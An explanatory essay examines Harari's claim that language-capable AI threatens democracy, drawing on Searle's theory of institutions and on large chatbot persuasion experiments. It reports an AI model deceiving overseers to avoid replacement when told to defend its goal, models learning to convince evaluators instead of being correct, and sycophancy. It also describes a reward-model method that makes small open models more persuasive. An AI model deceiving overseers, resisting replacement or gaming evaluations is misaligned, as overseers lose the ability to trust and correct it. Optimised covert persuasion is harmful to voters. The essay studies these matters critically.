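# AI systems that manipulate language and institutions: the risk to democracy and its relation to technical safety

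## What is the concern, and what does technical safety mean here?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that produce fluent language now help people find news, draft letters, get advice and do office work. Some historians, philosophers, lawyers and policy writers think these systems endanger democratic societies mainly through that fluency. Democracies depend on language because voters argue, courts write judgments and agencies publish rules. A machine that produces such language cheaply might persuade people, pass for a human, or take over institutions' written work. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made a well-known version of this argument. Technical safety is a separate field of research and engineering that aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. How well this work addresses the concern about democracy depends a good deal on where the harm comes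 from.

### How a language model learns to answer

A language model is a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to continue a piece of text. Developers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, they give it a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and have it predict each next word. After every prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, says that pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has learned a lot about language and the world, but it only continues text. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet.

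Post-training, which follows this general stage, shapes how the model responds. Developers show it examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever tendencies led to a high-scoring response. Software can check answers in mathematics or programming, but most conversation has no single correct answer, so developers ask people which of two responses they prefer. They often also train a second model, a reward model, to score responses as those people would. Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, including its politeness and its refusals. Post-training can also cause problems such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because people often like to hear that they are right and the model learns from their ratings.

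Once training ends, ordinary conversations do not change a model's weights. For each reply, the model processes the text of the conversation so far, sometimes with stored notes about the user. Everything specific to the user is in that text, so a company can load identical weights onto thousands of machines and run unrelated conversations at the same time. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 700 million weekly users in 2025, up from 200 million a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues. (A product like ChatGPT combines several models, so treating it as one model is a slight simplification.) If a political party hired a million canvassers, their temperaments would differ, and some would refuse a dishonest script. But if post-training gives a model a slant, that slant can appear in every conversation that runs on those weights.

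### A doctor, a seller and a friend

Persuasion, in the broad sense, means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, fairly or unfairly. Researchers measure the persuasive effect as the difference in average opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people exposed to the persuasion and a control group, so the measure doesn't distinguish fair means from unfair ones.

Suppose a doctor wants a patient to take a blood-pressure drug. She explains the trial results and side effects, and answers his questions. If he agrees, he does so for reasons he could check. By contrast, a seller who tells a buyer that the price goes up at midnight, when it does not, is deceiving him. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief in order to get a result. The buyer may still reason correctly from what he was told.

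Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning rather than giving them good reasons. For example, a friend who wants a loan might spend dinner praising his host's generosity. He may mean every word, so he isn't necessarily deceiving anyone. But the praise is no reason to lend him money; it works by making a refusal feel mean. Manipulation and deception can overlap. A seller's false deadline is deceptive, and it is also manipulative if the rush stops the buyer from comparing prices.

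Language models can generate text that corrects false beliefs and text that deceives. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a conversation from an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, argue people out of conspiracy theories. One participant thought that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel of the twin towers. The model's reply was that steel can fail without melting, because it loses about half its strength at 650 degrees Celsius. In a different experiment, researchers instructed Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, to defend its goal at all costs, then showed it messages suggesting that it would be replaced. When "management" asked where the new model had gone, it generated a reply claiming to be the new model. Much of this behavior was due to the instruction, so the transcript is better evidence of what the model could do than of what it would do without such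 an instruction.

### Where does manipulation begin?

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, argue that it is at its core hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) adds that online manipulation targets and exploits weaknesses in how the person makes decisions. This account fits digital technology well, because users rarely see what a system selects for.

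Robert Noggle points out in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) that a lot of manipulation, such as nagging and guilt trips, is in plain view. Some philosophers reply that manipulators need to hide only their intentions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide what he wants.

Other accounts treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty belief, feel an inappropriate emotion or pay attention to the wrong things. These accounts cover Iago but, again, not the nagging teenager. Accounts based on pressure cover the teenager, along with a doctor who lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses the drug, but they fit Iago less well. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will cover every case. Defining manipulation as bypassing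 or exploiting someone's reasoning also leaves some cases unclear. For example, a graphic picture of the damage from smoking may affect a smoker's feelings without telling him anything new, yet it isn't obviously manipulative.

Even an honest doctor must choose whether to describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients choose it under the first description. Some defenders of such "nudges" argue that, since some framing is unavoidable, choosing one deliberately cannot be manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into each other, but this does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. A chatbot also has to word its answer somehow, so much the same dispute applies to AI.

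Another question is whether manipulation requires intent. Software that tries out variations of a website and keeps whichever holds people's attention longest could settle on tactics that we would call manipulative in a person, even if nethe software nor its designer intended to manipulate anyone. Noggle sets out several possible responses, including dropping the requirement of intent, keeping it and concluding that the software does not manipulate, or using "manipulation" in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes carelessness as the criterion, meaning that a manipulator disregards whether the method of influence reveals good reasons to the target. A definition based on how the influence works has a practical advantage for AI, because researchers can ask whether a reply exploited a weakness without first deciding whether a model can intend anything.

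Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation should trouble a democracy in particular because it undermines autonomy, and respect for autonomy is a bedrock principle of liberal democracy. A published reply, *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argues instead that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulative technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically. That demand for evidence seems right, but it leaves open whether manipulation is wrong for some other reason.

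### What makes a banknote money

The rest of the concern is about institutions. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that people jointly recognise, such as a court, a currency, an election or a newspaper. The philosopher John Searle developed an influential theory of what this recognition does, centred on the formula "X counts as Y in C", where C is a context.

For a ten-pound note, X is a printed slip of polymer, Y is money, and C is roughly the British economy. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, whatever anyone thinks of it, but the note can be used to buy things only because people treat it as money and expect others to do the same. Searle calls this kind of role a status function. *John Searle's ontology of money, and its critics* explains that, in his theory, people collectively impose the status on the object, and the status enables the object to serve as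 a means of payment.

If everyone stopped accepting Bank of England notes tomorrow, the notes would no longer be money, even though the polymer would be unchanged. A forged note can circulate for years without becoming money, because people accept a rule that notes issued by the Bank count as money, and they misapply that rule when they mistake the forgery for one.

Language matters here because, for Searle, people create and maintain institutions through representations that work like declarations. A declaration makes something the case by representing it as the case, as when a chair declares a meeting open. If he is right, a machine that handles language well can produce the kind of representations that institutions depend on. This does not mean that the machine can create or destroy an institution. A verdict written by a chatbot would not send anyone to prison, however well written, because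 people recognise verdicts from judges. On this account, the danger would have to come through people ceasing to accept an institution, or through the people who hold roles in it, such as a judge who starts signing whatever the machine drafts.

The theory has critics. *Institutions* (2000), a chapter on Searle, observes that he uses the word "institution" much more broadly than most people do, and that one might think the government is the institution and money just one of the things it makes. In the exchange *The Construction of Social Reality*, Barry Smith disputes Searle's remark that even a blip on a computer disk can be money. Smith suggests that nobody can buy anything with the blip itself, which looks more like a record of money. Searle later conceded that with electronic money, no concrete object has the status of money. This damages his formula, but money still depends on people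 accepting it. It also draws attention to records, since the value of a bank balance depends on people trusting the ledger.

### Misuse, misalignment and structural risk

Misuse is harm done by a person who uses an AI system for a harmful end. Bengio and colleagues quote an AI company that found accounts trying to use its models to generate content for a covert influence operation, an organised effort to shift public opinion. The harm in such cases lies in the user's request, and the system may do exactly what it is asked.

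A misaligned system pursues something other than what its designers or users intend. In one experiment that the same report describes, researchers trained AI systems on feedback about their answers. The systems got better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. Nobody had asked for this, but the feedback rewarded answers for appearing correct, which is an imperfect measure of whether they are.

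Structural risk is harm that arises from many actors' combined use of AI, without any malicious user or malfunctioning system. One clinical study found that three months after AI support was introduced, clinicians had become about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. If most hospitals adopted such tools, each for sensible reasons, the profession could lose some of its ability to notice when the tools are wrong, though this is an extrapolation from one study.

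Technical safety has tools for the first two, misuse and misalignment. Against misuse, developers train models to refuse harmful requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor for abuse. Alignment research tries to give a system the aims its designers or users intend, and other researchers test for misalignment or examine a model's internal workings for signs of it. But designers and users may want different things. A companion app that keeps lonely people talking for as long as possible could be aligned with its maker's wishes but bad for its users. Bengio and colleagues allow for this by defining alignment relative to the intentions and values of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context.

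Their report similarly divides the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include misalignment and other failures, such as a model making up facts. "Systemic" is close in meaning to "structural" here and refers to risks from widespread deployment across society and the economy, whereas the EU's AI Act uses the word for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The report counts manipulation as malicious use, along with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

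That placement is a little awkward, which the report partly acknowledges by stating that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. Its section on manipulation focuses on misuse but also covers sycophancy and emotional dependence, which need no malicious user. The section refers readers to loss of control, which the report classes as a malfunction risk, and to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic. Loss of control is relevant because persuasion and deception could help a system evade oversight. The report's glossary more narrowly defines the safety of an AI system as being unlikely to cause harm "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions", which leaves out systemic risks.

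## How does Yuval Noah Harari argue from language to the loss of democracy?

Yuval Noah Harari trained as a medieval historian and became famous for *Sapiens*, a history of humankind that explains human dominance by people's ability to cooperate with large numbers of strangers. In April 2023 he argued in The Economist, in *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, that AI was gaining command of language, which makes such cooperation possible, and that this could destroy democracy. He has often restated the argument since then, and it has changed enough that an objection to the 2023 version may not apply to later ones. His book *Nexus* (2024) added an account of how societies notice and correct their mistakes. At Davos in January 2026 he emphasized that AI is an agent and not a tool. By that autumn he was mainly warning that people would stop understanding the systems that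 govern them.

### The argument of 2023

Harari was writing a magazine essay and did not number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Institutions such as law, money and religion consist of stories and rules that people invented and share.
2. Those stories and rules consist of language.
3. AI now produces language, and may come to tell stories and write laws better than the average person.
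4. AI can form intimate relationships with millions of people, and intimacy is the most effective way to change minds.
5. Democracy is a conversation, and conversations rely on language.
6. So AI could destroy people's ability to have meaningful conversations, and democracy with it.

Harari's statements about institutions, stories and democracy are largely matters of definition. Calling money a story, for example, is a way of describing money. A survey couldn't refute it, but we can ask whether it leaves out anything important. His statements about what AI can do, and about how intimacy affects opinions, are empirical. His conclusion is a forecast, and it needs another empirical premise that he never quite states, namely that enough conversations would go wrong, badly enough, for a democracy to stop working.

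Harari describes several ways in which AI might harm democracy, but he doesn't distinguish them clearly. If a woman spends an evening arguing about abortion online with a bot she takes for a fellow citizen, she is wasting her arguments, while the bot's messages may become steadily better at influencing her. Harari also imagines people relying on a single AI adviser as an all-knowing "oracle" and giving up newspapers. At the end of the essay, he writes that if he cannot tell whether he is talking to a human or an AI, "that's the end of democracy". Each of these claims would need its own evidence, because a bot that changes nobody's mind still takes up the woman's evening, and an adviser that everybody knows to be a machine could still have too much influence.

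### Is a court made of words?

Harari points out that people created human rights, which are not in anyone's DNA, by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90% of money is just digital information on computers, and he says its value comes from the stories that bankers, finance ministers and cryptocurrency gurus tell about it. Searle's theory of institutions is similar but more careful, and it relies on collective acceptance instead of stories. The difference matters because people can accept a currency for reasons that have little to do with a story, such as having to pay their taxes in it.

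A court needs language, but it also needs bailiffs who can seize a car, property laws that determine who owns it, and losing parties who usually pay before the bailiffs arrive. For many purposes it also needs people physically in the room, such as jurors or a defendant whom guards can take to the cells.

Harari knows that force matters. The journalist Ezra Klein began his New York Times interview with him, *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), by playing a clip of Stephen Miller, Trump's deputy chief of staff for policy, saying that strength, force and power govern the real world. Harari answered that if brute force were the only human reality, people would still be living in tiny bands of hunter-gatherers. That answers Miller well, but it shows only that force isn't enough. Harari later agreed that a country needs force to some extent for its security.

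Harari's best reply to the objection about force came at Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Soldiers can wield weapons, he said, but building an army requires convincing thousands of strangers to cooperate, and people do that with words. So large-scale force depends on language. But that cooperation also depends on force, since armies keep conscripts from deserting partly by coercion.

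It seems safer, then, to say that institutions depend on language and on several other things. This weaker premise still gives reason to worry about machines that handle language well, but it doesn't support Harari's later claim at Davos that AI will take over "anything made of words", including the legal system, books and religion.

Producing the words of a ruling is different from having the authority to issue it, which is why a chatbot's verdict sends nobody to prison. Of Harari's examples, Judaism challenges this distinction most, because in his account it grants ultimate authority to words in books, and to people only because they have learned those words. An AI system could easily remember every Jewish book, which no person can do. But a congregation would still have to accept the system's rulings, and perfect memory won't be enough if the members believe that only someone bound by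 the law can rule on it.

Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the session, raised a related doubt. She thought people might go on valuing human writing, just as they still value human sprinters although machines go faster. Harari asked her whether she would follow a human financial consultant with a life story or an AI consultant with better advice. Presumably most people would follow the better advice. But politics only partly resembles investing. A member of parliament who gets a letter about a hospital closure wants to know whether the argument is sound and whether a constituent wrote it.

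Harari's recent interest in legal personhood suggests he sees that command of language is not enough for AI systems to take over, since their legal status would hardly matter if it were. A legal person can open a bank account, sue in court or give money to a politician. Corporations already count as legal persons, but until now human beings have made all their decisions. Harari told Klein that people will really lose control when countries recognise AI systems as persons, because the systems could then run companies without any human accountability. In *The next 50 years*, a public talk in 2026, he said that the government of Argentina had announced a month earlier that it would grant this recognition.

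Klein objected that personhood can also create accountability, since a cheated customer can sue a corporation. Harari replied that AI companies want personhood for their systems because it would release the companies from liability. He also thinks that AI systems may come to be treated as persons without a formal decision. Bots have posed as people on social media for years, though no parliament voted to allow it. This seems the stronger part of his case, because authority over a court or a bank can also pass to AI without a vote if the people who hold it stop exercising it.

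### Friends, bots and the shortage of attention

Whether AI handles language "better than people" depends on which people, and on what the language is for. In 2023 Harari asked what would happen once AI surpassed the average person at telling stories and writing laws. At Davos he said that, if thinking means putting words in order, AI already thinks better than many people. But remembering every statute, writing a graceful paragraph, being right and changing a voter's mind are separate abilities. A system could remember statutes far better than any human and still be no better than a decent canvasser at changing a voter's mind. The claim about manipulation depends on the ability to change minds, and Harari cites no experiments on that ability.

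The economist Pierre Lemieux discussed the essay on Econlib in 2023, and a reader called MarkW objected in the comments that millions of people already produce political content every day for free, so there is already more text than people have attention for. Lemieux asked him to imagine 100 million bots arguing online that QAnon, a conspiracy movement whose followers treat anonymous posts as scripture and one of Harari's own examples, tells the truth. MarkW asked where anyone would read all this. Many publications had closed their comment sections years earlier because trolls and simpler bots had overwhelmed them.

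Another reader, Dylan, answered with the example of a "wrong number" text message that he knew to be a scam and had been replying to. These scammers may chat for weeks or months to build trust before asking for money, and at the time each conversation took human labour. A chatbot that remembered everything the victim had said could do the same work much more cheaply. So the argument about scarce attention is fairly convincing about floods of public posts, but less so about private conversations, where the victim gives their attention willingly. These are only arguments in a comment section, but they identify the part of Harari's essay that the argument about surplus text does not address.

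That part is the premise about intimacy. Harari's evidence for it in 2023 was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who said publicly in June 2022 that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Lemoine lost his job over the claim. Harari thought the claim was probably false, and asked what else AI could induce people to do if it could make them risk their jobs. This is weak evidence, because Lemoine was one man, and acting on a belief about a chatbot's inner life doesn't show that a chatbot could have changed his vote.

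Harari wrote in 2023 that the battle for influence was moving from attention to intimacy. By the time he spoke to Klein, he could point to people who had AI friends, boyfriends and girlfriends, though he said they were still a small minority. He also described more exactly how the influence would work. Getting someone's attention long enough for her to read an article may not change her opinion of a politician, but a close friend who drops small hints over several months might.

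Klein added that the companies design chatbots to encourage this attachment. A chatbot doesn't need to say "I" or offer its "honest opinion", and he said he could feel such phrases affecting him even though he knew what they were. His remark fits the account of manipulation as exploiting a weakness, and it implies that the people who choose how a product talks are responsible. It doesn't show that the attachment carries over into politics, since someone may be very fond of a companion app and still find it irritating or odd when it brings up the election.

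Harari also imagines rival AI systems competing to form relationships with the same voters. Their political effects might then partly cancel out, as the effects of advertising sometimes do when both parties buy it, but other harms would remain. He told Klein that children who spend more time with AI than with parents or friends may take it as their model for a relationship, and that nobody knows what the consequences will be. He calls this an experiment on billions of people, and if that description is right, forecasts should allow for a wide range of outcomes.

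### What the conversation is for

Calling democracy a conversation is partly right, but democracies also have votes, rights, and governments that leave office when they lose. If democracy is defined as conversation, then a country with dreadful public debate has lost its democracy even if it votes out a corrupt government at the next election, which would be a strange way to use the word.

*Nexus* provides the background to Harari's argument. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, a conversation with Gardels, he said that large-scale cooperation requires many people to agree on laws, norms, values and plans, and that information connects them. Such a network can hold people together around a mistake as easily as around the truth. Harari therefore cares a great deal about what he calls self-correcting mechanisms, which he explained at length to Klein. Liberalism assumes that people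 will make errors. Elections let voters admit they were wrong last time, and independent courts and a free press are other ways of finding mistakes.

Harari compares two founding texts. The US Constitution permitted slavery, but it was written in the name of "We the people" and included a procedure for amending it. The Tenth Commandment also takes slavery for granted, since it forbids coveting a neighbour's slaves, but nobody can amend it because it is presented as the word of God.

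The fifth premise of the 2023 argument is better if it is based on self-correction. Public conversation matters to democracy because it is how voters learn that a policy has failed and agree on whom to blame. Damaging that conversation therefore damages democracy to the extent that it stops people from correcting their government. Whether it does so is an empirical question, and one could look for signs such as scandals that no longer lead to election defeats because half the voters never believe the reports.

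It also gives a more measured reading of Harari's line about not knowing who is human. In 1787 and 1788, New Yorkers could weigh the arguments "Publius" made for the new Constitution without knowing that he was three men. So hidden authorship alone doesn't end democracy, although Publius could not have held a private conversation with each reader.

Harari uses history to link conversation to democracy. In *The next 50 years*, he said that there were small democracies in the ancient and medieval worlds, but that historians know of no large one before the modern era. Athenians could gather in the main square, whereas the people of medieval Portugal had no way to talk to each other as a nation. Newspapers, and later radio and television, made that possible, so he argues that a major change in information technology shakes the democracy built on it. It is plausible that newspapers helped make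 large democracies possible, but mass schooling, railways and richer states arrived over much the same period, so it is hard to say how much newspapers contributed. Many democracies also survived the arrival of radio and then television, so the history supports an "earthquake", Harari's word, better than it supports collapse.

He thinks the most recent upheaval began with social media. In the 20th century, newspaper editors decided what millions of people would discuss the next day, and he notes that both Lenin and Mussolini edited newspapers before they became dictators. Algorithms now make many of those choices. Social media companies set them to increase "engagement", the time users spend on the platform and how much they react, and Harari says the algorithms came to promote hatred, greed and fear because these increase it most easily. He told Klein that people who read conspiracy theories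 all day distrust governments, newspapers and universities, but trust the algorithms that show them the theories. In his view, trust has moved from people to algorithms. That conclusion may be misleading, because someone who scrolls through a feed may be trusting the people in the videos and never think about the algorithm.

Klein suggested, more hopefully, that AI might bring people back towards a common set of facts after social media had divided them, because different AI models tend to give similar, fairly conventional answers and people on X ask the chatbot Grok to check facts. AI might even help societies correct themselves, by handling more information than people and institutions can absorb.

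Harari partly agreed. If the Russian government wants a model that calls Russia a democracy, it has to train the model on an enormous amount of text and then somehow teach it to lie about this subject but not others. He said a government can do that for a few subjects but will get a bad model if it tries too many. This point is in tension with his fear of the oracle. A single adviser that millions of people consult may be more accurate than the feeds they read now. However, many people would share its remaining errors, and fewer people are in a position to notice errors when everyone asks the same source.

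### Whose agent?

Harari told the World Economic Forum that the most important thing to know about AI is that it is an agent, by which he means something that makes decisions and comes up with new ideas on its own. A knife is a tool because a person decides whether to use it to cut salad or commit murder, but AI, he said, is a knife that can decide for itself. He told Jiménez Barca (2026), in *Yuval Noah Harari*, an interview for El País, that AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016, played as no human had before.

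AlphaGo is a good example of an agent in this sense, and it shows that an agent can find new ways to reach a goal without having chosen the goal itself. The program found moves that surprised everyone, but it used them to win at Go, the aim its developers had given it. The social media algorithms in Harari's account also had a goal set for them, by companies, and they did harm by pursuing it.

Harari gives two different answers about whose aims AI will serve. At Davos he compared AI systems to immigrants who would probably be loyal to a corporation or government in the United States or China. He told Klein that, further in the future, AI systems would probably be loyal to themselves. He illustrated this second possibility with the legend of a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies in the north. The mercenaries won, noticed how weak and divided their employers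 were, and took the country.

These fears call for different remedies and partly conflict. In *The next 50 years* Harari warns that American or Chinese providers could keep a "kill switch" and turn off the AI systems that other countries' governments and armies depend on. A system that its maker can switch off is under rather firm control, and the problem for its foreign customers is that other people hold power over them. The mercenaries are frightening because nobody could switch them off. Both fears could come true, at different times or with different systems, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

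In the same talk he says that Silicon Valley promises a god that will also be a slave, and calls this a contradiction. It sounds like one mostly because of the words "god" and "slave". The alignment problem is whether people can build a system with superhuman abilities that reliably serves aims they have chosen, and the meanings of those words don't determine the answer.

Harari said at Davos that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that the last four years have shown that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive" and have learned how to lie. The will to survive is his strongest claim about agency and the least supported. The experiment with Claude 3 Opus is evidence that a model can produce deceptive text when instructed to defend a goal, which is a smaller claim. To support the larger one, one would want to see a model avoid shutdown across many settings,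 without any such instruction and when staying on did not help with its assigned task, but Harari offered no evidence of this.

The comparison with evolution doesn't show that AI systems would have a drive for self-preservation. Over billions of years, living things that avoided death left more descendants, whereas training rewards language models for predicting text and for pleasing raters or passing tests. Training might produce something like such a drive, particularly in systems that have to keep working on long tasks, but this needs evidence. Little in Harari's argument about democracy depends on it, because a chatbot could mislead voters on behalf of a party or an app company without any drive to preserve itself.

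### Born in the office

In 2026 Harari began to describe AI as a natural bureaucrat, the theme of his Tanner Lecture on human values in Oxford that May. People cooperate with strangers through bureaucratic systems such as law and finance, according to the description of the lecture that accompanies Video Highlight's *AI has hacked the code of human civilization*. An AI system can remember every law and transaction, so it would be suited to making decisions about bank loans, university places, prison sentences and military strikes. Harari also responded to the objection that AI succeeds only in narrow, artificial environments and would be helpless in a jungle. He answered, in Video Highlight's summary, that human intelligence is confined to its surroundings too. People have spent millennia filling theirs with records and forms, creating an environment in which software does well.

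In October, Business Today reported a sharper version of the comparison, in which Harari said that people were born in the forest and find the office alien, while AI systems are "born in the office". His greatest fear is now a "collective dementia", in which people are alive and physically safe but can no longer understand the financial, legal and administrative systems around them. A cow can see human beings but has no idea that money exists, although the price of beef determines how long it lives. Harari expects people to be in a similar position towards an AI-run financial system in 10 or 20 years.

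Harari gave the same warning to Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, in a conversation recorded in London in August. Suleyman was more hopeful, as the Romanian site Ziare reported in *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură persoană*. He pointed to humanity's record of adapting and to what AI could do for medicine and materials science. Harari accepted those possibilities and asked who would control the resulting abundance.

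This argument differs from the one Harari made in The Economist in 2023, where the danger was that AI would persuade people, befriend them or cut them off from one another. Now AI need not change anyone's opinion. Voters could debate honestly with other human beings and elect whomever they liked, and the winners would still be unable to understand the system that sets mortgage rates. Manipulation plays almost no part in this argument, and the danger is closer to what is called structural risk than to misuse. It is also no longer specific to democracy. Harari asked Klein what it would mean for a democracy or a dictatorship if no human being understood finance.

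Klein objected that markets are already like this. They produce outcomes that nobody chose and that often nobody can explain, and societies live with them. Harari agreed, but argued that AI could remove a limit on the system's complexity. Until now, only people could make the decisions, so somebody had to understand at least part of the system.

His example is the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, an investment that bundles many loans together and sells the bundle in slices. Few people understood CDOs, and the politicians who were supposed to regulate them did not. Investors made billions for some years before the crash of 2008. The example supports his claim that incomprehensible finance is dangerous, but it supports his comparison with cows less well, because people, unlike cows, were able to respond, though late and at extreme expense. After the crash, governments rescued banks,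 investigators reconstructed much of what had gone wrong, and legislators passed new rules.

The analogy also leaves out that people, unlike cows, would have a say in whether they end up in that position. They would have to connect AI systems to banks and courts, and they could insist on systems that auditors can follow, or limit what a system may do without a person's approval. It is uncertain whether they would accept such rules, especially if competitors didn't. Human approval may also give people little real control. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reported in *Autorul „Sapiens” crede că AI va primi controlul sistemului financiar mondial* that Harari told The Economist that people still pull the trigger while AI increasingly selects the targets. An officer who has only seconds to approve a recommendation may be unable to judge it properly.

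In the same interview he said that AI systems will take control within ten years, and immediately added that this is not inevitable. Together, the two statements are a warning about what will happen if nobody acts. His premise that people will stop understanding their institutions is an empirical claim, and the date he gives for it is a guess.

### Lemieux's objection

In the 2023 essay, Harari called on governments to require safety checks before companies release powerful AI tools, set up an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration for new technology, and make AI disclose that it is AI. He argued that such rules would help democracies rather than make them fall behind more ruthless regimes, because unregulated deployment would create social chaos, which benefits autocrats and ruins democracies.

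Lemieux, a critic of state power, partly agreed with the essay. On Econlib he described history as two races, one to discover the secrets of the universe and build something like intelligence, the other to educate enough people to resist swindlers and tyrants. He thought humanity's future would be bleak if the first race finished before the second, and he was not confident about the second. But he called it a "tragic illusion" that a state in control of AI would protect people from the robots, since it might instead unleash them on individuals who disobey. He argued that the risk would be much lower if individuals, companies, decentralised governments and other institutions could all share AI freely.

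Harari's reply about autocrats does not answer this objection, because he was addressing competition between countries. Lemieux is worried about what a democracy's own government might do with the powers it acquires. The same rule could keep bots out of an election and let a minister decide which models citizens may use.

Lemieux treats regulation and control as nearly the same thing. But an agency can test drugs before they go on sale without making or prescribing them, and a duty to label bots gives a government little power to abuse. A licensing system, under which nobody may train a model without permission, would give it much more. His alternative, leaving AI free, also assumes that AI would then spread widely. Harari describes the opposite in *The next 50 years*, where two countries and a very small number of corporations control most of the world's data and lead the race to build better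 models. If Harari is right, leaving AI free could produce the concentration of power that Lemieux fears, though in private hands.

Harari and Lemieux disagree less than they seem to, since both fear power that nobody can check. Harari's own idea of self-correction suggests testing any regulator by whether courts can overrule it, reporters can examine it and voters can remove the people who run it. He didn't apply that test to the agency he proposed in 2023. An AI regulator that passed it would answer much of Lemieux's objection.

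## How well can AI systems change people's minds?

Harari's claim about manipulation depends on how well AI can change people's minds, which researchers have tested in several large experiments. Chatbots instructed to persuade often shifted average opinion on political issues by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, typically in 10 or 15 minutes, and did better than expert human persuaders working in the same format. Most of the change faded within months. The participants were also paid volunteers who heard only one side, so the experiments are better evidence of AI's persuasiveness in conversation than of its effect on an electorate.

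### How a persuasion experiment works

Suppose researchers want to test whether a chatbot can persuade people that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. Each participant first rates their agreement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns some participants to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the power stations, and the rest to a control group that has no such conversation. Afterwards everyone rates their agreement again. If the average is 61 in the chatbot group and 51 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 10 points.

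The control group matters because opinions can change for other reasons. People may think harder when they answer a question a second time, or a reactor may break down during the study. These events affect both groups about equally, so they cancel out when researchers compare the two averages. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows which participants started out opposed.

An effect of 10 points is an average, so everyone could have moved by 10 points, or one person in five by 50 and the rest not at all. It also isn't a share of votes, because someone who moves from 20 to 30 still opposes the power stations.

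### Nineteen models and 707 issues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest experiments of this kind, published in Science in December 2025 as *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Participants discussed political issues, drawn from a set of 707, with one of 19 language models. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven, which took about nine minutes. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to the leading products of spring 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

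Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by AI. Conversations were more persuasive than the written message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. Earlier that year, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had found that interactive messages were not clearly better than a generic one. Their experiments were smaller, so they may have missed a difference of this size.

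Hackenburg and his co-authors then looked for what made some chatbots more persuasive than others. One possible factor was the model's size, which they measured by the computation used to train it. Each tenfold increase in computation came with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. The gain was 1.8 points among a set of openly available models that the researchers gave identical post-training. They found no reliable link between size and persuasion among the companies' own products, probably because each company does its post-training differently. For example, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. That is slightly more than the 3.2 points that the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

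The model's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. The researchers wrote eight prompts based on theories of persuasion. They told the model in one prompt to tell stories, in another to appeal to the participant's moral values, and in another to ask about the participant's views and listen before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing. The most effective prompt was to supply a lot of facts and evidence. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic prompt.

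The researchers also counted checkable factual claims, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. This figure comes from comparing the average results of different prompts. A prompt that increases the number of claims may also change other things about the conversation, so 10 extra claims won't necessarily add 3 points.

### How a reward model picks a reply

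The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked best used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained to predict how much a participant's opinion would change, given the conversation up to a certain point. They trained it on 56,283 earlier conversations in which they knew the size of that change.

The participant began the conversation by writing, for example, that nuclear power is too expensive. The chatbot then generated at least 12 possible replies. One might compare the cost with that of offshore wind, and another might mention jobs. The reward model scored each reply by how much it was likely to change that participant's opinion, given the conversation so far, and the software sent the reply with the highest score. The process repeated each time the participant answered.

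The reward model left the chatbot's weights unchanged and selected among replies the chatbot could already produce, which makes the method fairly cheap for anyone with suitable conversations to train on. It raised the persuasiveness of the openly available models by 2.3 points. A small one, Llama 3.1 8B, went from about 6 points to about 9, which put it level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The average gain for the companies' products was only 0.6 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too similar to leave much choice. The researchers also trained open models to imitate more than 9,000 highly persuasive conversations, but this made no clear difference.

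These results bear on misuse because a company can train its own chatbot to refuse to run a covert campaign, but it can't stop someone from attaching a reward model to a small open model on their own machine. The procedure also favours the kinds of reply that tended to come before a change of opinion in the training data, without checking whether they are true.

### Candidates and conspiracy theories

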